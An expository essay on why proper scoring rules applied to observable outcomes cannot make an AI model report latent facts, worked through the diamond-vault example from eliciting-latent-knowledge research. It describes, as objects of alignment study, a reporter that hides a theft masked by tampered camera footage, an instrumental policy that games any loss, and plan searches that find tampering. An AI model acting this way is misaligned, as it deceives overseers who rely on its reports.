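# Why scoring an AI model's predictions of observable outcomes does not make it report what it knows

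## Proper scores, observable outcomes and hidden facts

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against the actual outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Such rules began in meteorology in the mid-twentieth century as a way to grade rain forecasts. Statisticians, economists and organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them, and developers now use them to train and test AI models.

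The formulas can score a prediction only if somebody observes the outcome. But an AI model may have information about things its graders can't see, such as a flaw that reviewers missed in a program, or the fact that a camera no longer shows what is in front of it. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Proper scores seem suited to this problem because they are designed to penalize misreporting, but how far they help depends on what goes into the formula.

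### Grading a belief of 0.7

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, started from a complaint about his own trade. Weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to work out the weather, and so were tempted into "playing the system". His remedy, for an event that either happens or does not, is the loss (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures below.)

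A forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7, and her loss is the squared error of her report. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.5, she loses 0.25 either way. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it stays dry, so her expected loss is 0.30. For any belief q and report r, the expected loss is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The first term reflects her own uncertainty, and her report doesn't affect it. The second is the extra loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals q.

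The logarithmic score is the other standard choice. Its loss is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) gives a one-line proof that reporting one's belief minimizes the expected loss. The extra loss a forecaster expects from reporting something else is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, which is never negative and is zero only when they match. In the general definition in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), S(P, Q) is the loss that someone who believes Q expects from reporting P. The loss S is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every belief Q and every report P, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

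Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. The table gives the same forecaster's expected loss under four scores when she believes the probability of rain is 0.7. Logarithms are natural, and "wrong call" counts a forecast of 0.5 or more as a prediction of rain.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear, \|p − y\| | Wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 | 0.30 |
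| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** | 0.30 |

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that under the linear score, a forecaster does best by forecasting 0 or 1 unless she believes the probability is exactly one half. Counting wrong calls is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because the count depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. If she believes the probability is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives her the best expected score under this count, but so does forecasting 0.99.

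A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only when the forecaster wants a good score on average, but contests give forecasters a reason to aim for first place instead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to shaping his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. They warn that AI benchmarks can favour the same behaviour, because a model that makes all its political forecasts as if one result of a coming election were certain is more likely to rank first than a model that states its real probabilities.

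For hidden facts, the more important condition is that the score depends on the outcome as somebody recorded it. Suppose that whoever settles the questions gets 2% of them wrong at random. A forecaster who is certain that the answer is "yes" should then report 0.98, the probability that "yes" will be recorded. Paleka and colleagues make this point about the logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident forecast very heavily when the record is wrong. The 0.98 is still an honest report of the forecaster's belief about the record.

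The same applies to training, since Frongillo and Waggoner note that proper scoring rules and the loss functions of machine learning are the same mathematical object. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the logarithmic score as widely used in language modelling. Given an input x, a strictly proper loss is lowest on average when the model outputs the true distribution of the outcome given x. For a language model learning from human text, the outcome is the next word somebody wrote. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The claim is false, but it is quite a good forecast of what people write after "breaking a mirror brings".

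### Who can see what

An *evaluator* is the person, program or AI model whose judgment sets the score or training label. An *observable* is anything the evaluator sees and can use to set that score or label. A *latent fact* is a fact about the world that the evaluator does not see, though the model may know it.

Whether a fact is latent depends on what the observer can measure and interpret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A fact can also be latent for someone who has the data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams all its laser range readings to a human operator who cannot interpret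 them. The shapes of the objects around the drone therefore remain latent for the operator, while the AI on board may have an excellent idea of them.

Friedl and colleagues define training so that the quantity it maximises can take only observables as inputs. Evaluators can still ask about a latent fact, but they cannot grade the reply against it.

The *predictor* is the model, or part of a model, that learns to forecast observables. The *reporter* is the model, or part of a model, that answers questions about what the predictor knows.

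### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond in an automated vault. The version here is simplified, and its frequencies are invented. Each night a plan runs in the vault. The plan is a long sequence of actions that the predictor receives as input but no evaluator can follow. The evaluators see only one camera's picture. The predictor can determine from the plan which of three kinds of night it is.

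| Night | Share of nights | Diamond | Camera shows | Best forecast of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | there | diamond | diamond |
| Open theft | 6% | gone | empty stand | empty stand |
| Theft with tampering | 4% | gone | old footage of the diamond | diamond |

The evaluators score the predictor on the camera picture. It forecasts "diamond", "empty" and "diamond", each with probability 1, and its Brier and logarithmic losses are both zero every night, which is the best possible score. The forecast, the picture and the score are the same on safe nights as on tampered nights.

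The score does reward knowledge. A predictor that could not read the plan would do best to forecast "diamond" with probability 0.94 every night, for an average loss of 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. The score also rewards knowing about the tampering. A predictor that foresaw the theft but missed the old footage would forecast an empty stand and lose a full point on 4% of nights. Christiano and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since it could hardly forecast what a camera that no longer shows the room will display without taking the tampering into account. The inference is somewhat weak when only two pictures are possible, because a predictor that mistook a tampered night for a safe one would make the same correct forecast by luck. It seems much stronger for a detailed video feed, which is harder to predict correctly by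 luck.

Now the evaluators ask the reporter whether the diamond is in the vault. They would like to score the answer with y = 1 if the diamond is there, but they have only the picture, not that y. If they set y from the picture instead, then on a tampered night a confident "yes" gets a penalty of 0 and a confident "no" gets a penalty of 1. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but it elicits the probability that the camera shows a diamond.

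### Calibrated, truthful, honest

People use several different words for a model whose answers deserve trust, and the vault pulls them apart.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is a property of a whole set of predictions and is separate from accuracy. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. She is worse calibrated, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score correctly ranks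 her higher, with an average loss of about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform guess.

In the vault, calibration does not rule out concealment. Suppose a reporter uses only the camera image. It gives a probability of 0 that the diamond is there when the image shows an empty stand, and 90/94, about 96%, when the image shows a diamond. Over many nights these probabilities match how often the diamond is there, so the reporter is perfectly calibrated about the latent fact. Yet on every tampered night it reports 96%, even though the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone.

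A *truthful* answer states what is the case. An *honest* answer states what the speaker believes, which Friedl and colleagues formalize as the most probable value given the agent's own model of the world and its observations. *Truthful AI* calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. A system with false beliefs can give an honest answer that is false, or a true answer that is dishonest. Suppose a diamond is still in place, but the predictor misreads a plan and concludes that it is gone. The answer "it is gone" is then honest but false. A reporter that just repeats what the camera shows would correctly say the diamond is there, but this would be dishonest because the predictor believes otherwise.

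Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave 30 language models prompts that supplied a reason to lie about some fact. They then asked about the same fact several times without pressure, and took consistent answers as the models' beliefs. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The method only detects a difference between a model's answers with and without pressure, so in the vault example, a reporter that always repeats the camera picture would pass as honest. Catching it would require another way to find out what the predictor believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers have no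 insight into what a model believes.

### What a score rewards and what training produces

Asking whether scores can make a model honest mixes up a question about incentives with a question about training.

The incentive question is what an agent with given beliefs has reason to say if it wants the best expected score. Research on scoring rules has traditionally studied this question, and algebra can usually settle it. If the evaluators grade the reporter every night against the picture, honest answers lose it a full point on 4% of nights, or 0.04 points a night on average. The reporter therefore has a reason to answer "yes" on tampered nights, and applying a more sophisticated strictly proper rule to the same picture would not remove that reason.

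The training question comes up when several habits of answering score equally well. Suppose the evaluators use only nights whose plans are simple enough for people to follow, and suppose these are all either safe nights or open thefts. Every label is then correct. A *direct reporter*, which answers with what the predictor's own model of the world implies, scores perfectly. So does a *human simulator*, which answers with what the evaluator would believe after seeing the picture. An agent with either habit has no reason to change it, so incentives don't determine which habit a trained model ends up with. That depends on how training selects among habits that score equally well, and Christiano and colleagues do not think it obvious which one it would select. Friedl and colleagues describe the same tie in a model that learns from a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Even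 if the engineer never errs in training, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdicts rather than correctness, and the difference shows only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

Any score computed from answers and labels alone, whatever its formula, gives the two reporters the same marks on those nights, because they give the same answers. They disagree on tampered nights, when the evaluators see a picture of a diamond and have no correct label to compare the answers with.

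## What a scoring rule can extract from a forecaster

The Brier score extracts a forecaster's probability that an event will happen. Other scores extract an average, a median, or a level she expects the outcome to exceed only one time in twenty. Statisticians know a good deal about which features of a belief a score can extract. People who disagree about how to get hidden knowledge out of an AI model still accept this mathematics.

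Nearly all research on scoring rules concerns beliefs about the outcome that the evaluators score. Scoring rules cannot elicit beliefs about a latent fact, for a basic reason that can be proved in a few lines. Evaluators can sometimes score a noisy observation of the fact instead, but this works only if the forecaster cannot predict the noise.

### One number from a whole belief

Suppose a forecaster has to predict, with a single number, how many minutes late a train will be. She gives it a 60% chance of being on time, a 30% chance of being 10 minutes late and a 10% chance of being an hour late. Her best answer depends on the score. The table gives her expected loss, so lower is better.

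| Score | Report 0 | Report 9 | Report 10 | Report 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (r − y)² | 390 | **309** | 310 | 2,910 |
| Absolute error, \|r − y\| | **9** | 10.8 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.8 per minute too low, 0.2 per minute too high | 7.2 | 5.4 | **5.2** | 10.2 |

She minimizes her expected squared error by reporting her mean, 9 minutes, and her expected absolute error by reporting her median, 0. Under the rule in the last row, raising her report by a minute adds 0.2 to her penalty if the train is no later than the report, and subtracts 0.8 if it is later. She should therefore keep raising her report until she is at least 80% sure that the train will be no later than that, which happens at her 0.8-quantile, 10 minutes. Similarly, a penalty of α for each minute the report is too low and 1 − α for each minute it is too high elicits the α-quantile.

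A *property* is any function of the forecaster's probability distribution over the scored outcome. A property is *elicitable* if some score makes its correct value the only best report, whatever distribution the forecaster holds. When a property has several correct values, as the median sometimes does, any of them may count as best. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces the general idea to unpublished work by Osband in 1985 and the word "elicitable" to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008.

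Gneiting also ran a simulation to show what happens when the score doesn't match what the forecaster was asked for. A "statistician" who knew the process behind a volatile asset price predicted its true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of this lopsided distribution was less than half the mean. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61.

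Many scores elicit the mean. Savage showed in 1971 that, given some smoothness conditions, they all have the form

S(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r),

where φ is a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards. Choosing φ(r) = r² gives squared error. To see why the form works, take a forecaster whose mean is μ. Her report affects her expected loss only through φ(r) + φ′(r)(μ − r), which she wants to be as large as possible. This is the height, at μ, of the line that touches the curve at r. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so its height at μ is greatest when it touches the curve at μ itself. If φ is strictly convex, no other report does as well. The probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 or 0, so the proper scores for yes-or-no events belong to the same family.

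### Why variance needs a second number

Some properties are not elicitable, and Osband's test identifies most of them. If a property is elicitable and two beliefs share a value of it, any mixture of the two must also have that value. In other words, the property's level sets are convex.

The proof uses only the fact that expected losses average. Suppose that a score elicits the property, and that the beliefs F and G both have the value t. Let H be the mixture that gives weight λ to F and 1 − λ to G. The expected loss of a report r under H is then

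λ × (expected loss of r under F) + (1 − λ) × (expected loss of r under G).

The report t is the unique minimizer of each of the two terms, and therefore of their sum, so the property must take the value t at H.

Variance fails this test. A forecaster who is certain that the train will be on time has a variance of 0, and so does one who is certain that it will be 10 minutes late. But a forecaster who gives each outcome a 50% chance has a variance of 25. Any score that makes 0 the best report for the first two forecasters also makes it the best report for the third.

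The evaluator can still obtain the variance by asking for two numbers. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2018) describes how to ask for the mean of y and the mean of y², with the loss (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)². The evaluator then computes the variance as r₂ − r₁². The forecaster with the three train delays would report 9 and 390, which gives a variance of 390 − 9² = 309. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) points out that the mean and the variance are also elicitable as a pair, because they can be computed from the two reported averages and vice versa.

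The *elicitation complexity* of a property is how many numbers the evaluator has to ask for to compute it. Variance has complexity 2, but only if the allowed reports are restricted in some way. Otherwise every property would have complexity 1, because a single real number has enough digits to encode a whole distribution. Frongillo and Kash restrict the reports to "identifiable" properties, which are those for which some formula in the report r and the outcome y averages to zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, that formula is r − y.

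Observing more outcomes can also reduce the complexity. If the evaluator observes two independent outcomes from the same distribution, half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average. Scoring a single reported number by its squared error against that quantity therefore elicits the variance. Frongillo and Kash caution that scores of this kind assume much more about what the evaluator can observe.

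So the result on variance limits the form of the question more than what the evaluator can learn, because an evaluator who applies a strictly proper score to the forecaster's full distribution can compute any property from the answer. In practice, the incentive to report some properties accurately may still be very weak. Brehmer and Strokorb study measures of how heavy a distribution's tail is, meaning how much probability it gives to extreme outcomes. When two distributions are mixed, such a measure takes the larger of their two values, however small the share of the heavier-tailed one. A forecaster who leaves out a one-in-a-billion chance of a heavy tail can therefore get the measure completely wrong and lose almost nothing in expected score. They prove that proper scores can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences of this kind.

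### The most likely outcome

The *mode*, or most likely outcome, needs closer attention, partly because Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty relies on it. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, an evaluator can elicit the mode by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong guess and 0 to a right one. The expected loss of guessing x is then 1 − P(x), which is lowest for the most likely x. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, report that this is essentially the only score that elicits the mode.

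A corollary by Brehmer and Strokorb seems to contradict this. It states that if the forecaster may hold any mixture of the allowed beliefs, a property with finitely many values is elicitable only if it is constant. The conflict comes from ties, because their definition of elicitability requires a single best report. If one belief favours "yes" and another favours "no", some mixture of them makes the two answers equally likely, so both guesses have the same expected loss. The simple score works if the evaluator accepts either answer in a tie, or if ties never occur.

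For continuous outcomes the mode is the peak of the density, and Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits it if the forecaster's belief can have any density. Frongillo and Waggoner note that researchers had widely expected this, but the mixture test could not establish it because the mode passes that test. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler later showed that the result holds even for continuous densities with a single peak. Their proof starts with a density that is almost flat over some interval, with a slight peak at a point a. A score that elicits the mode must give a lower average penalty for reporting a than for reporting another point b. If the slight peak moves to b, the order must reverse. But both densities can be made arbitrarily close to the same flat density, so under the flat density the two reports must have the same average penalty. Applying this argument to every interval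 that contains both points eventually shows that the penalty cannot depend on the report.

Asking the forecaster for several numbers instead of one does not make it possible to elicit the mode of a continuous distribution. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that no finite list of identifiable properties is enough to compute the mode, even if every belief is a mixture of bell curves. An evaluator can instead elicit the midpoint of the likeliest interval of a chosen width, by giving a penalty of 1 whenever the outcome falls outside the interval of that width centred on the report. The difficulty of eliciting a continuous mode does not explain the problem in the vault example, because "Is the diamond there?" has only two answers. If the evaluators could observe the truth, penalising wrong guesses would elicit the likelier one.

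### Beliefs that agree on everything the evaluators see

The properties above are all functions of the forecaster's belief about the scored outcome. When that outcome is the picture, her belief about it does not determine whether the diamond is there.

Write her belief as a joint distribution P(o, l), where o is everything the evaluators observe and l is the latent fact. They choose a score S(r, o), which can depend on her report r and on o. The report may be a probability, a full joint distribution over o and l, or a long written explanation, and S may be any formula at all. Her expected loss from reporting r is

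Σ P(o, l) S(r, o) = Σ P(o) S(r, o),

where the first sum runs over both o and l and the second over o alone. The latent fact drops out because S does not depend on it.

If two beliefs give the same probabilities to the observables, every report has the same expected score under both, so a report that is uniquely best under one is uniquely best under the other. If the two beliefs differ about the latent fact, then no score on the observables can make the honest answer uniquely best under both.

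A forecaster who can read the plan is certain that the camera in the vault will show a diamond on both safe and tampered nights. Let A be her loss for answering "yes, the diamond is there" when the picture shows a diamond, and B her loss for answering "no". Honesty gives her a strictly lower loss on safe nights only if A is less than B, and on tampered nights only if B is less than A, so no score can do both. If the evaluators set A equal to B, the score is proper in the weak sense, but only because her loss is the same whether or not she lies.

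Scoring many nights together does not help. Suppose the evaluators know that about 4% of nights are tampered with, and they penalize a reporter that says "no" too rarely or too often when the picture shows a diamond. A reporter that always says "yes" does badly. But one that says "no" on the right number of nights, picked at random from those with a diamond picture, scores as well as one that names the nights of the actual thefts. Two beliefs that differ only in which of two diamond-picture nights was tampered with predict the same sequence of pictures, so the same argument applies with o as the whole sequence.

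The condition is that the beliefs agree on *everything* that could enter the score, including anything the evaluators see later. If somebody opens the vault on a random 1% of nights and applies the Brier score only then, the expected loss is 1% of what it would be with an inspection every night. An honest answer is again the only best one, provided that the forecaster cannot tell in advance when the inspections will happen. (In peer prediction, other agents' reports become part of what the evaluators see.)

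If tampering only slightly changes what the evaluators see, the scoring rule gives only a slight incentive to report it honestly. Suppose tampering produces a visible glitch one time in a thousand, and losses range from 0 to 1. The expected loss of any given report then differs by at most 0.001 between a safe night and a tampered one, so the advantages of honesty on the two kinds of night add up to at most 0.002. Multiplying all the losses by a thousand would restore the incentive, but it would also multiply the random variation in each night's score by a thousand.

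All of this is about incentives. The 2026 impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues is about training on feedback and needs a separate argument.

### Uncertainty about a probability

The same reasoning settles a question in machine learning. Developers would like a model that outputs "50%" to also indicate whether the figure reflects a well-understood coin toss or a guess made in ignorance. They call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. One approach trains the model to output a *second-order* distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible probabilities.

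Suppose a forecaster knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Her second-order belief puts all its weight on 0.5 for the first coin, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the second. She expects heads with probability 0.5 on a single toss of either coin. The score depends on the observable toss and not on the latent make of the coin, so any given report has the same expected score for both coins.

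*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) defines the expected loss by drawing a probability p from the forecaster's second-order belief and then drawing the outcome from p. This expected loss depends on the belief only through the average of p, so no score on single outcomes can make an honest second-order report the only report that minimizes it.

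In the January 2023 version of their theorem, they make a stronger claim, that an honest report is not even among the best reports if the loss meets either of two conditions. This seems too strong for the first condition. That condition requires the loss to be nearly continuous and to fall exactly when the average probability given to the actual outcome rises. With two outcomes, applying the Brier score to the average of the reported distribution meets the condition, yet an honest report is still one of the best, tied with every other distribution that has the same average. The weaker conclusion, that an honest report is not the only best one, needs neither condition. It is enough to show that the score cannot reward a forecaster for revealing how unsure she is of her 50%.

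Outcomes can still expose some bad second-order reports. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model "epistemically calibrated" if, across the cases where it outputs a given second-order distribution, the event happens as often as that distribution's mean. A model would fail if its confident 50% forecasts came true half the time but its unsure 50% forecasts came true only a third of the time. Hoarau proves that in a model that passes, the distribution's spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. This limits the test's use for getting honest reports, since a model with calibrated means would also pass if it attached a spread to each forecast at random.

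A score on pairs of tosses of the same coin can distinguish the two beliefs, because the forecaster expects two heads with probability 0.25 from the fair coin and 0.5 from the other one. Training data usually pair each input with a single outcome, so they seldom allow such a score.

### Correcting a noisy camera

Often the picture is a noisy version of the truth with known error rates, which falls between the cases covered so far, where it was either treated as the truth or useless. For this case, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) adapts a method from machine learning with mislabelled data. The resulting score is computed from the noisy picture but equals, on average, an ordinary proper score computed from the truth.

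Let y be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone, and let z be 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty stand. Let e₁ be the probability of an empty stand on camera when the diamond is there, and e₀ the probability of a diamond on camera when it is gone. Start from any proper loss S(r, y). The aim is to find a loss C(r, z) that averages to S(r, y) in both cases:

(1 − e₁) C(r, 1) + e₁ C(r, 0) = S(r, 1)

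e₀ C(r, 1) + (1 − e₀) C(r, 0) = S(r, 0)

For each report r these are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − e₀ and the second by e₁ and subtracting removes C(r, 0). Removing C(r, 1) in a similar way gives the other half of the solution:

C(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀) S(r, 1) − e₁ S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

C(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁) S(r, 0) − e₀ S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

In the vault, the camera always shows the diamond when it is there, so e₁ is 0. Thieves take the diamond on 10% of nights and mask the theft with old footage on 4% of nights, so the camera still shows the diamond in 40% of thefts and e₀ is 0.4. The corrected losses for the two extreme reports under the Brier score are as follows.

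| Report | Camera shows diamond | Camera shows empty stand | Average over all thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (r = 1) | 0 | 1.67 | 1 |
| "Stolen" (r = 0) | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |

Consider a forecaster who can tell from the plan that there will be a theft, but not whether the thieves will mask it. If the evaluators applied the uncorrected Brier score to the picture, she would do best to report 0.4, her probability that the camera will show a diamond. Under the corrected score she does best to report 0, her probability that the diamond will still be there. That report gives her a loss of 1 if the theft is masked, but the negative loss if the stand is visibly empty offsets this on average. On safe nights the corrected loss equals the ordinary Brier loss, and she reports 1.

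This is consistent with the result about beliefs that agree on the observables, because this forecaster expects different observations on a safe night than after a theft. She gives the diamond picture a probability of 1 if the night is safe and 0.4 if there is a theft.

For the Brier score, applying the correction is the same as measuring the squared distance from r to a relabelled picture, apart from a constant that the report cannot affect. In the relabelled picture, a diamond counts as 1 and an empty stand counts as −2/3 instead of 0. Its average over all thefts is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0, which is the correct value for a missing diamond. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves a closely related result for scoring a forecast before the outcome is known. If the outcome is replaced with a stand-in between 0 and 1, squared error against the stand-in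 is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in equals the true probability on average.

Witkowski and colleagues tried this on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their stand-in for the real outcome was the average of the crowd's forecasts, pushed towards 0 or 1. The resulting scores predicted which forecasters would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the real outcomes. They acknowledge that such a stand-in will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. This is plausible for people in a tournament, but less obviously so for a model trained on the scores.

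The correction also requires the evaluators to know the error rates. If they believed that thieves masked only 20% of thefts, when the true figure was 40%, a forecaster certain of a theft would score best on average by reporting a 25% chance that the diamond was still there. To learn the true figure, the evaluators would presumably have to open the vault on a sample of nights. Liu and Chen also propose estimating error rates from how often several agents' reports agree, which is a form of peer prediction.

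Even with the right rates, the corrected score becomes noisier as the camera gets worse. When a forecaster correctly reports a theft, the score's variance is e₀/(1 − e₀), which is about 0.67 if thieves mask 40% of thefts and 99 if they mask 99%. The evaluators then need far more nights to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. If e₁ and e₀ sum to 1, the picture is statistically independent of the truth, so no correction exists.

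But for latent knowledge, the most important assumption is that the forecaster has no information about when the camera will err beyond its error rates. The two equations average over the errors at fixed rates, so they give her expected loss only if this holds. Liu and Chen ensure this by assuming that different agents' signals are independent given the truth, and Witkowski and colleagues by assuming that the forecaster knows nothing about the particular value the stand-in will take. The assumption fails for the predictor in the vault, because it reads the plan and its training on camera pictures rewards it for predicting exactly which thefts the camera will miss.

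A forecaster with that ability knows that the camera will show a diamond on the night of a masked theft. Her losses are then those in the first column of the table, 0 for "safe" and 1 for "stolen", so she says "safe". On open thefts she says "stolen", and her loss is −0.67. Her average loss over all nights is −0.04, compared with 0 if she is completely honest. Lying therefore lowers her loss by an average of 0.04 a night, exactly as much as it did when the evaluators scored her answers against the raw picture.

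The evaluators cannot fix this by using a separate error rate for the masked thefts. The camera shows a diamond on every one of those nights, so e₀ is 1 and the two error rates add up to 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

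## The case that training on judgments cannot tell an honest reporter from a human simulator

In a 2020 essay, Paul Christiano described what he called "inaccessible information". Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can check each prediction against her words. A good model may build a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts, because her thoughts help to explain what she says. But if the developers ask the model what Alice is thinking, they have nothing to check the answer against. They face the same problem when they can check what a financial statement shows but not how much money its owner really has, or what appears on a computer screen but not whether somebody has broken into the computer.

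Developers could still reward answers that look right. Let L(x, y) be the loss for answering question x with y. It compares y with the facts where the developers know them, and otherwise measures how plausible and consistent y is. The developers can compute L, so a capable model can learn to predict it. Christiano's fear was that training would produce a model that always gives the answer with the lowest loss, whether or not it believes that answer. He called this the *instrumental policy*. If the model predicts L perfectly, no honest model can have a lower loss, because for every question

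min over y of L(x, y) ≤ L(x, honest answer to x).

Even the best choice of L can only make the two sides equal. Christiano makes much the same point in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), where he says that a model could learn to game any loss function the developers pick. This is mainly a worry about capable models, because a model that understands its graders poorly would often miss the minimum.

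Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) illustrates the problem with planetary motion. In its example, people have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's mechanics. They train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it forecasts accurately many days ahead. They then want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They don't know the true law, so they can't check the explanation against it, and instead reward explanations that are short and plausible. This trains the model to give plausible explanations, which may be far from the truth. One commenter doubted that the model would have discovered Newton's laws at all, since people in ancient times could predict the positions of the stars without them. The doubt is fair, because accurate forecasts alone don't show that a model has found the true law.

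Flint blames the way developers build such models. They define a large space of possible models, set up a test, and search for a model that scores well. Nobody would run a chopstick factory this way, with one department making sticks of every shape and another returning only a score. He argues that people need to look inside a model to know whether it is honest, and that engineers should design more of an AI system from first principles, as they do with aeroplanes. Christiano replied in the comments that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that he saw his job as preparing for the worst. Another commenter, who worked on an architecture with a hand-written learning algorithm, found the problem of inaccessible information still very hard there. This seems right, because engineers who understand every line of a learning algorithm may still not understand what it has learned from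 a book. Flint's argument therefore makes a stronger case for looking inside models than for designing them by hand.

### From predictor to reporter

The 2021 report stated the worry as a specific training problem. In its version of the vault, an AI system searches through many sequences of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. A plan that loses the diamond but shows old footage of it looks as good as one that protects it, so a thorough search may find a plan that involves tampering even if nobody was looking for one. If the reporter answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was still there, the evaluators could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

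Christiano and colleagues add the reporter to the predictor's neural network as a second output, or "head". It shares the part of the network that infers what is happening, and developers train it to answer questions in words. The developers have reliable answers only for situations they understand, so they let a weak AI run the vault while they collect training data. This AI may tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everybody notices. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will still answer honestly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

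Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano recalls that over seven years of conversations about alignment with machine-learning researchers, a large fraction of the optimists expected that capable models could be made to generalize this way. But many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

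### What each reporter computes

To test the hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values. To make a prediction, the predictor sets the variables it has observed to their observed values and computes the probabilities of the others.

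A very small net for the vault might have four variables. The plan points to "thieves take the diamond" and "the camera plays old footage", and both point to the picture. Given the plan on a tampered night, the predictor assigns probability 1 to the theft and the old footage, and forecasts a picture of the diamond. Its variables include the theft and the footage, even though its forecast includes only the picture.

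The evaluators have their own Bayes net, with different variables. A *direct reporter*, which the 2021 report calls the direct translator, works out the value of each of the evaluators' variables from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while the evaluators have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct reporter goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then chooses the matching value. On a tampered night it answers that the diamond is gone.

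A *human simulator* takes much less from the predictor. It uses only the plan and the video, including the part of the video that the predictor has forecast, and then reasons as the evaluators would if they had seen the same things. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for the answer of an idealized person who makes no mistakes:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

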